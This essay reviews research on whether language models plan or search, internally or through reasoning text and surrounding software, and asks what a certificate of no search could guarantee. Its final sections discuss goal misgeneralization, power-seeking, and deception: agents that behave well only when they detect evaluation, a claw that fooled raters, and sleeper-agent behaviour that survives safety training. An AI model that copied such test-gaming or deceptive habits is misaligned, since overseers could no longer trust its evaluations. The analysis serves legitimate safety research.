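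Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little incentive to plan backwards. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct text so far. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction is still based on "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model does continue from its own output, so they expect this training to create more pressure to plan. Models with more reinforcement learning may therefore not be as limited as Qwen-3.

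### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model ignores

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether a model contains information about a rhyme and whether it uses that information. They studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The first test used linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary prose, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. These results suggest that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break, but probes alone don't establish this.

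Ma and Rui then used activation patching. While a model completed a couplet that began "She felt a sudden sense of fright", they inserted activations from a run in which the line ended with "fear". If the model relied on a plan at the line break, patching there should make it rhyme with "fear" instead.

| Model | Switched rhyme after patching at the line break, all layers | Switched rhyme after patching the first line's last word, all layers |
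|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information stored at the line break. The other two models relied on the word "fright" itself. In those two, the line break may attend strongly to the word before it and so pick up rhyme information that later steps don't use. This result fits Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3, in which the model retrieves the rhyme near the end of the line.

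In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads. Patching the route through those heads reproduced about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is far too large to be an accident of the sample. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the Llama model is more than twice as big as Gemma. The gap also doesn't show that Qwen and Llama can't plan, because a model that can still look up the word it has to rhyme with doesn't need a plan at the line break.

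### A puzzle with no local cues

Rhymes don't reveal how many steps ahead a model can plan. For that, researchers use star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre:

```
         7 -- 2 -- 9
       /
    4 -- 1 -- 8 -- 5
       \
         6 -- 3 -- 0
```

The model gets the graph in this picture as a list of links in random order (8 5, 4 6, 2 9, 1 8, 3 0, 4 7, 6 3, 4 1, 7 2), together with the start, 4, and the target, 5. In the version used in *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), it must immediately name the first node on the way to the target. The answer is 1, because 5 is linked to 8, 8 to 1, and 1 to the start.

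The links near the start node, 4, don't show which branch is correct. Nodes 7, 1 and 6 each appear twice in the list, once beside 4, and each begins a branch of the same length. The node numbers are assigned at random, so they don't help either. A model that uses only the start node's neighbors will be right a third of the time. To do better, it has to follow the links from one end of a branch to the other, and lengthening the branches by one node adds a step.

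Xu and colleagues adjust for guessing. With k branches, a model's skill is

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. If a model is right two-thirds of the time on graphs with three branches, its skill is 0.5. Its latent planning capacity is the greatest depth at which it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

Despite the name, a model can have a high capacity without searching. Only one path leads back from the target, so the model can follow it to the start without considering any alternative. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes this as much simpler than searching over the paths and backtracking. Xu and colleagues examined attention patterns in a small transformer that had learned the task. With four or five branches, it attended to the target in its early layers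 and to links progressively closer to the start in later ones. An inspector could correctly certify that a network working this way does not search, even though it chooses its first step based on what lies at the end of the branch.

### Why earlier results disagreed

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the star-graph task in 2024 and reported that transformers trained on next-token prediction failed at it completely. In 2025, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers that handled at least 15 steps of look-ahead almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues argue that the results differ because the two groups trained their networks differently.

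In the original task, the model writes the whole path, "4 1 8 5". During training it sees the correct earlier tokens, so once it has been given 1, it can find 8 and 5 by looking up the next link each time. It can get most of the tokens right without learning to choose the first step. Xu and colleagues removed this shortcut by asking only for the first step. They also tested shorter branches than Bachmann and Nagarajan had.

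Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow and deep problems in training. A network could learn to follow one link, then two, and so on, because each deeper problem repeats the same operation once more. Xu and colleagues trained each network on a single depth, which leaves training with little partial progress to reinforce. On a graph with four steps, for example, a network that correctly traces two links back from the target still can't identify the correct branch, so it scores no better than one that traces none.

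| Model | How it learned the task | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer first learned to name any node next to the start, and its accuracy stopped improving at the level of guessing. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs. Giving it 16 or 32 layers instead of eight did not get it past three steps. GPT-4o solved graphs with 31 nodes and three steps but failed on graphs with 13 nodes and six steps, so graph size wasn't the problem for the larger models.

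These figures are a generous measure of what the models could do. At six steps, GPT-5.4's average skill was 0.63, well above guessing but far from reliable. Qwen 3-32B solved five-step graphs almost perfectly when they had four or five branches, but did no better than guessing with two, three or ten. If five steps were the most it could compute, we would not expect it to fail with two branches and succeed with five. It looks more like training only sometimes taught the model the method.

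Models could also plan further than the depth they were trained on. After fine-tuning on five-step graphs, the best one did better than guessing on graphs with eight steps (or nine, according to one passage of the paper). Fine-tuning directly on graphs with six, seven or eight steps never produced any skill. When models failed beyond their training depth, they often named a node on the correct branch other than the first, as if they had stopped tracing too early. This mistake accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

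In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the path from the target back towards the start, such as "5 8 1" for the example above. After about 20 training updates, the language models solved graphs with 20 steps, the most tested. Writing the path turns one long computation into a series of single lookups, and the model also learns from the training data which method to use. To separate these two effects, the researchers gradually deleted the written steps from the small transformer's training data. It learned to do up to six steps without writing them, twice its earlier limit, but only on graphs with two branches.

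### How far the architecture could reach

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can carry out a search policy that looks ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps when it chooses each move. Once the network has gathered each node's neighbours, every further layer can double the distance it covers, much as Liu and colleagues' shortcut combined moves into pairs and then into fours. With eight layers, the formula gives 33 steps. The eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained on final answers managed three. The two designs differ in detail, and the proof uses weights chosen for the purpose, but the gap supports the view that the difficulty lies mainly in finding the method.

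Changing the training objective can make the method easier to find. Several groups have trained transformers to predict more than the next token, using the version of the puzzle in which the model writes the whole path:

- *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next two tokens on a small star graph, and it learned to reason backwards from the target. A larger network showed the same attention pattern on graphs with five branches.
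- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) had transformers learn which tokens would come sooner and which later. On its largest graphs, this was the only objective that led to perfect accuracy, and predicting several tokens at once failed.
- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state, and they succeeded on every star graph tested.

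Xu and colleagues reply that such objectives are not typical of leading models, which mostly learn from next-token prediction or written reasoning. That is a fair defence of their figures for current practice, but it also means a developer could raise the ceiling by changing the objective, without building a larger model.

### Later models

Xu and colleagues doubted that the limitation would suddenly disappear in the most capable models. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, and cost limited them to fine-tuning GPT-4o on 100 examples per type of graph, so both models might have done better with more training.

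A test from September 2026 suggests that newer models can do much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed when told to give its answer as the first token, without a chain of thought (CoT). The tests recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. GPT-5.5's scores come from an earlier run with a different prompt.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
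| N-hop lookup (following a chain of N lookups) | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (rearranging objects in few moves) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, the longest in the test. This doesn't show that Astra has a latent planning capacity of ten, because the model is given the starting point of a lookup chain, whereas in the star-graph task it has to work out that it should begin at the target. But both tasks repeat one simple operation, and ten error-free repetitions make it hard to treat seven or eight as a general limit for language models. Astra reportedly runs each token through some of its layers more than once, which would give it more sequential steps than its number of layers suggests.

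The post also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but that estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut the estimate from 150 minutes to 19.

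The overall figure, whatever its correct value, doesn't measure how far Astra plans. Astra's horizon was only about 20 seconds on Tower of London and about a minute on chess puzzles. The longer estimate comes from its strength on other tasks, including mathematics and detecting sabotage in code.

Even these scores may understate what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. When the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the model more tokens to compute over before it answers. One commenter also noted that the results are reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. For both reasons, it is risky to treat a model's highest measured score as a certificate of what it can't do.

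A ceiling on star graphs is also weak evidence of a ceiling on problems where familiar patterns reveal where a path leads. Xu and colleagues chose star graphs because these graphs lack such patterns, and they acknowledge that real tasks often have them. Chess positions contain many, and Chessformer reaches master strength with one forward pass per move.

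## Search spread over reasoning tokens and surrounding software

These tests measure what a model can work out before it writes anything. In ordinary use, a language model may write thousands of tokens before answering, and a program may call it hundreds of times. The whole system can then search even if no single forward pass does.

### A loop that makes a searcher

The arithmetic game Countdown gives a small example. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number at most once. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7 and 9 and the target is 48. A language model can propose a few next steps, and it can rate from 0 to 1 how promising the resulting numbers look. A short program calls it as follows:

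```
1. Put the starting numbers on a list.
2. Take the highest-rated entry off the list.
3. Ask the model for next steps from that entry.
4. If a step gives the target, stop.
5. Ask the model to rate each result, add the results
   to the list, and go back to 2.
```

The model proposes three steps: 7 × 9, which leaves 3 and 63 (rated 0.6); 3 × 9, which leaves 7 and 27 (0.5); and 7 + 9, which leaves 3 and 16 (0.3). The program tries 3 and 63 first, but the model's proposals from there give only 60 and 21. It goes back to 7 and 27, which give 34 and 20, and then to 3 and 16, which give 48. A program that followed only the highest rating would not have reached 48.

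Each call to the model only proposes or rates candidate steps. The program stores the candidates and chooses among them, though it contains no knowledge of arithmetic. Every forward pass could therefore have a valid certificate of no search while the system as a whole runs a textbook tree search. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes several systems that divide the work this way between a language model and an ordinary search algorithm.

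Running a network inside a search loop can make it play much better. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's policy network alone earned a rating of 2292, and the same engine with 400 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search earned 2858. At that gap of 566 points, the policy alone would score about 4% against the version that searches. Part of the gain comes from a second network, which the search uses to evaluate positions. That network was rated 2418 on its own, so search added at least 440 points over either network alone. AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 with its policy alone to 2470 with search.

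The program around the model can rely on the model even for the rules of the game. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on games written as text. It works out the new board after a move, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. Adding a tree search that relied on the model for all of this raised its estimated chess rating from 2923 to 2988 with 100 simulations and to 3209 with 2,000. The ratings with search are rough because the searching versions were too slow for the time limits on which the rating scale is based.

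Loops help outside games too. Jiao, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy of Thoughts*, compared methods of getting programs out of the same four-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Average score on five programming benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 45.9% |
| Model revises its own answer | 45.7% |
| Best of 20 attempts | 52.8% |
| Tree of Thoughts (tree search over partial solutions) | 54.2% |
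| RethinkMCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) | 57.1% |

The best of these search methods gained 11 points, but making 20 attempts and keeping the best one, which is also a form of search, was enough to get more than half of that gain.

### What written steps add

A language model already runs in a loop of its own, because it adds each token it writes to its input and runs again. If f(x) is the next token after text x, and the dot joins two pieces of text, then

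fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where fᵏ(x) is the text after k written tokens. A network with 16 layers that writes 100 tokens can carry out up to 1,600 layers of computation in sequence, as long as the tokens pass on the intermediate results.

No fixed number of layers is thought to be enough to track five shuffled cups. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on an equivalent task. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Transformers that wrote the arrangement after every shuffle solved the task. In a control, the researchers trained the network to predict the intermediate arrangements but did not let it read its own results back. It did not solve the task, so the written steps did more than supply extra information during training.

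Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T logic gates by writing T tokens. For a circuit that computes "B and not A", the first token gives the value of "not A" and the second combines it with B. Each new pass starts from a result already computed and can use all the layers again. The list of 500 numbers that helped GPT-6 Astra adds only room to compute in parallel, without adding sequential steps.

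Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. For an input of length n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more, but not whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two places |
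| About n | The final state of any finite-state system, including the cups |
| About n² | Whether the one-way map has a route |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Some of these limits depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, although training did find a method in the language models that learned to write out paths through star graphs. Deciding whether a route exists is one of the simplest search problems. If the conjectures hold, a single pass cannot solve it on large maps, but a model that can write enough steps can.

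### Search written out as text

The most direct way to get a model to search in text is to train it on examples of searches. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the steps of 12 simple search strategies on 500,000 Countdown problems, including wrong turns and returns to earlier numbers. Only about 57% of these searches found a solution. A model trained on them solved 51.3% of new problems, while one trained on just a correct solution to every problem solved 25.7%. The first model's choices didn't closely match any of the 12 strategies. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved some problems that none of the strategies could.

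Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, did the same with A*, which always explores next the position with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach position n and h(n) is an estimate of the steps remaining. Their model first learned to write out every position that A* considered. The researchers then had it write many searches for each training problem, kept those that found a best solution in less text than the original, and trained the model on them. After repeated rounds, it found best solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had started by imitating.

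Schultz and colleagues trained their board-game model to write a small tree of moves and replies, evaluate the final positions and work back to a choice, all in one model call. They refer to this as internal search, as opposed to external search by a program. In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest, but after writing out the three best lines one step further, it chose a capture on g6, the only winning move. On 5,980 positions, it wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when it was allowed a larger tree.

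Reasoning models can also learn to backtrack without examples of search. Developers give them problems with checkable answers and use reinforcement learning to make them more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, note that DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its solutions, regardless of the content of its reasoning. DeepSeek nevertheless reported an "aha" moment, when a model appeared to have a sudden realization partway through its reasoning.

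It is hard to tell when a reasoning model is really backtracking. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used a language model to read the reasoning and count the places where it abandoned one approach and returned to an earlier step. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) defines backtracking more formally, as a move from one state to an earlier one. Such a move is easy to check in Countdown, where a state is a list of numbers, but not in pages of ordinary prose. "Wait, let me try another way" might mark a real return to an earlier state or just be a phrase that often came before right answers in training.

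### Whether the written search does the work

Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with mazes, where a program can check every written step. They trained transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its solution. One model's training data also included the A* search for each maze, while another's paired each maze with the A* search for a different maze.

| Text before the solution in training | New mazes solved | Valid searches among solved mazes |
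|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| A* search of the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| A* search of another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The third model wrote a search that didn't fit the maze and then gave a correct route, so it can't have found the route by following that search. The extra tokens may have given the network more passes to compute the route, or carried information that the checker couldn't read. Either way, a model can learn to write something that looks like a search while solving the problem by other means.

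The second model's searches were nearly all valid on familiar mazes. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, a similar model solved far fewer, and up to about half of its correct answers came after an invalid search. The check is strict, since one illegal step among thousands of tokens makes a search invalid, but the decline is still large.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the written searches more valid. For a model trained on mazes with loops, it raised the share of similar mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes in the table, validity stayed at about 98%. These models are much smaller than commercial reasoning models, which may rely more on what they write. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat backtracking in a model's text as proof that it searches.

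*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) applied linear probes to the activations of a three-million-parameter model trained on a harder version of Countdown. The probes could predict whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be right. By the end of the text, given one successful and one failed attempt, a probe could identify the successful one about 94% of the time. But shifting the activations in the direction associated with success did not consistently improve the model's reasoning. The activations contain information that would help the model decide when to backtrack, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it.

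Even a real search can abandon a branch without good reason. In the paper's example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The search multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, abandons that branch and finds 10 × 50 − 75. The abandoned branch also had a solution: 10 ÷ 10 is 1, 3 − 1 is 2, 50 ÷ 2 is 25, and 450 − 25 is 425.

### Training the search back into the weights

Search run by a program or written out in text can also improve the network's first guess through training. Leela's policy network learns from the tree searches it guides, so the next searches start from better suggestions and give it better moves to learn from. With each round, the network can do in a single pass more of what previously required search. Training can also reduce the need for written steps, as when Xu and colleagues gradually deleted them from a small transformer's training data.

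Jiao and colleagues go through this cycle while the model works on a single problem. Their system searches for programs that pass a set of tests. If none passes them all, it compares each attempt's score r with the scores of the other attempts in its group:

A = (r − average score) / standard deviation.

If four programs pass one, two, two and three of four tests, their values of A are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The system adjusts a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to make the fourth program's text more likely and the first one's less likely. It then searches again with the adjusted model and deletes the adapter when the problem is finished. The average score rose to 64.0%, seven points above the best search without training.

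### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some newer designs pass hidden vectors from one step to the next instead of text, which gives a network more sequential steps without any words for people to read. One of them, CODI, trains a model in two modes. The model writes out its reasoning in the first mode. In the second, it produces a few hidden vectors instead, and its internal state just before the answer must be similar to the one in the first mode.

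Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether the hidden vectors carry out the steps. They trained a small CODI model to start with a number, repeatedly multiply it by the next input and add 1, and keep only the remainder after division by 50. With two or three steps, they could read the intermediate results from the model's activations, but with four or more, they could reliably read only the last one or two. In the two-step version, accuracy fell to 3.8% when they stopped the answer position from attending to the hidden vectors and the markers around them.

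The arithmetic explains why the model could skip early steps. If the current number is 7, 12 or 17 and the next input is 10, the result is always 21, so the model can get the right result without working out which of the three numbers it had. With a prime modulus instead of 50, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different numbers different. On those tasks, the model was less accurate and the signs of step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared. A model trained to reproduce the effect of written reasoning therefore may not carry out the steps.

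Other designs run the same layers repeatedly. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats a block of four layers. With 30 repetitions and two layers at each end, a pass has 124 layers in sequence. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest serial computation without a readable step. Huginn is easier to inspect than one would expect from 124 sequential layers, because its output layers can produce an answer from the state after every repetition.

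Cui and Ye tracked the model's leading answer on 260 multiple-choice questions. The answer changed in 32% of cases, for example from "fish" to "echinoderm" on a question about how to classify a starfish, and 52% of the changes ended at the right answer. In 72% of them, the model switched away from the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. The paper compares this with a 25% chance level. A third is a fairer baseline because there were only three wrong options, but 72% is still well above it.

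Cui and Ye call this process search. The model compares several candidates, but the question supplies them, and the experiment doesn't show that the model explores what follows from each. Its leading answer would also sometimes change if it were only refining an estimate with more computation. The case for search is weaker here than in the Sokoban network, where researchers found the routes and the mechanism that chooses between them.

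### Which unit the certificate covers

An inspector could certify a single forward pass, a model that may write up to a stated number of tokens, or a deployed system with all its software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls tools, stores state and runs the model again.

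A certificate that a model does not search within a single pass does not show that it does not search across passes when it writes out its reasoning. In the Countdown example, no pass compares alternatives, and a model could write out the same proposals, ratings and returns without a program. The inspector would have to examine how each pass uses the text of earlier ones. The claim must also state the token limit, because a model that can't complete a search in 20 tokens might complete one in 20,000.

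A certificate for the model and its token limit does not cover the deployed system, because a few lines of code can add search by requesting 20 answers, testing them and keeping the best. If the model's weights are public, anyone can add that code, so the developer can't certify every system people build from it.

A certificate that no set of components in a deployed system searches also covers every forward pass, but only on the inputs that this system gives the model. Another harness could supply different inputs. Evidence that a deployed system searches doesn't show that the model inside it does.

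Search in a harness is easier to find than search in activations because the loop is ordinary code, and developers can record every candidate and its score. They may still not know why the model gave a candidate its score, and the model could be running another search internally to produce that score.

The certificate must also specify the weights, because training on search results can change what the model does in a single pass. Jiao and colleagues' system changes its weights while solving each problem and then deletes the changes. A certificate for the original model would not cover the version that produced the answer, and inspectors could not examine that version afterward because it would no longer exist.

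## Which dangers of an optimizer pass to a policy that imitates it

A certificate that a network does not search helps only against dangers that depend on search. Some dangers that researchers fear from optimizers require a system to compare plans while it runs. Others require only that training selected a policy for its results, so a policy that imitates a planner could pose them too.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

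In 2020 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that a system could competently pursue the wrong goal without searching. Barnett imagined a program that learns to land a spacecraft on the Moon. Two flags mark each landing pad, but in training the pads are also always red. The program might learn these rules:

```
red ground to the left:     left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
red ground to the right:    left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
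red ground directly below:  both thrusters 35%
```

The program identifies the situation and carries out a stored response, without comparing landing sites or predicting what a thruster will do. If the real pads are blue and a crater is red, it will skilfully steer the craft into the crater.

Three rules can't do much harm, so Barnett also described a more capable program whose switch could call powerful subroutines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding the fastest route is a search. Barnett replied that the mistake is in the switch, and that the route-finder correctly finds the way to whatever destination the switch gives it. This is a good answer to the claim that misaligned behaviour must come from a misaligned search. But an inspector who checked every component would still certify only the simple lander, because the capable program contains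 a search.

Hubinger thought that Barnett had described an ordinary optimizer whose objective depends on a switch, and that inspectors could read such an objective fairly easily. Barnett answered with the example of a person who must become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent a single objective that this person maximizes, but we could do the same for a calculator, and it wouldn't help us understand the person or the calculator. The disagreement matters in practice because a tool that looks for an objective inside a search would find nothing in the lander.

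Hubinger also suspected that only optimization produces abilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous, but was unsure. The commenter who had objected to the route-finder also asked why humans evolved to search over actions if heuristics would have worked as well. Policies that play master-level chess in one pass, or restack 488 blocks without a search program, weaken this objection for particular tasks but leave it unanswered for a system that has to cope with the whole world.

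*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of failure in trained networks. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal. One agent was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

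Another experiment used an environment suggested by Barnett, in which an agent moves through a maze collecting keys. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns rewards. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that levels with three keys and ten chests hardly distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests, because an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests.

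These networks had no loops and no built-in planner, but nobody has certified that they don't search. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments don't address mesa-optimization. They define the failure by behaviour alone, comparing two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible goals R

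p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over fixed policies d

Here η is the weight given to each goal or policy beforehand. If the path earns little reward but p_agent is larger than p_device, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a grid test, a policy that walked to where the goal had been in training had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Because the calculation uses only the path, a table of stored moves to the old goal would score the same as a breadth-first search for it.

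More varied training greatly reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophes. Thorstad argues that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is pointless, and that no known case comes close to what a catastrophe would require. A model that can explain what its designers wanted won't necessarily do it, but Thorstad is right that these agents were small and played simple games.

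Search can make a wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a planner with a learned model of the next state, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and another of the reward, p(rₜ | sₜ). If the reward model is wrong, improving the state model makes the planner better at reaching the wrong goal. An imitator without separate models can also have the wrong goal, but nobody can make it more competent just by giving it a better model of the world.

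### Power-seeking

Many arguments about AI risk hold that systems with very different goals would all seek power, because staying switched on and keeping options open help with almost any goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim that doesn't require the system to search. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can either run into a ghost and die at once, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four, so a player that maximizes points stays alive in most cases.

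To generalize this, let θ be whatever sets the system's target, such as a reward function, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that the system brings about an outcome in the set B. Shuffling the values in θ among the outcomes gives a family of versions θ′. The system is n-retargetable from A to B if n different shuffles can turn each version that favours A into one that favours B, without producing any version twice. The theorem says that in this case

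(number of θ′ that favour B) ≥ n × (number of θ′ that favour A).

In the example, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2, which gives 4 ≥ 2 × 2.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the system chooses. It also covers a player that picks one of the three outcomes at random, since two of them involve staying alive. It doesn't cover a player that always runs into the ghost, because changing the points wouldn't affect what that player does.

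Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. Suppose we give a planner each of the six orders in turn, record its moves and train a separate policy on each set of recordings. If the policies copy the planner accurately, four of the six will avoid the ghost, even if each policy is only a table of moves. The copying must be accurate because a training method that can't produce competent policies isn't retargetable. The learning algorithm DQN, for example, never learned to leave the first room in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no reward function could make it seek the options outside.

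The theorem counts versions of the target without weighting them by how likely they are. Thorstad criticizes this step in an earlier theorem by Turner and others, which concerned optimal policies. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped. That doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes to the list would also increase the number of criminal versions without making crime more likely. This criticism applies equally to the later theorem and seems the most serious one.

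Thorstad also objects that resisting shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity, so the claim that agents will seek to disempower humanity needs its own argument. Thorstad's other objection is that designers could replace the single "off" state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, so either shutdown is easy to arrange or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

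*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the theorem to goals that networks might learn in training. Critics replied that a network that learned a random goal compatible with its rewards would be very unlikely to behave like the cheese-seeking maze network, which still went for the cheese or the usual corner in new mazes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is a common goal. It argues that the idea often doesn't help predict behaviour, because many options can't be ranked by power, but that it helps more when an agent could gain near-absolute power.

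A certificate of no search doesn't answer the counting argument, but search might still matter in practice. One commenter on the earlier theorem suggested that training may be good at producing networks that follow rules and bad at producing planners. A rule-following network might earn high rewards and still not resist shutdown in a situation its rules don't cover.

### Deception

Training could produce deceptively aligned behaviour as a habit, even though deceptive alignment seems to require a network to work out that it should behave well during training. The habit would be a switch, "If this looks like a test, behave well", much like the rules of the lunar lander.

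Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stop their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resume it afterwards. Those that happened to behave well during evaluations survived, probably without predicting how the researchers would react.

Training from human feedback can favour deception in a similar way. In another example, people rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball, and it learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. Learning this didn't require any idea of what a camera is, because movements that looked successful earned more reward and became more common. Supervisors who penalize the misbehaviour they notice may similarly select for misbehaviour they don't notice.

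A habit of this kind would work only if the policy recognises the test. A system that reasons about its situation might recognise an unfamiliar test and invent a suitable lie, whereas a policy with a stored habit might reveal its deception. But a network could learn to recognise a wide range of tests without comparing plans. Developers who used Hubinger's precursor check to watch for search would then miss the habit.

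Such habits can also be hard to remove. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which deceptive "sleeper agents" kept their hidden behaviour through standard safety training. The researchers installed that behaviour on purpose, so the study is evidence that a deceptive habit can last, but not that ordinary training would create one.

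### Extra computing time and unforeseen plans

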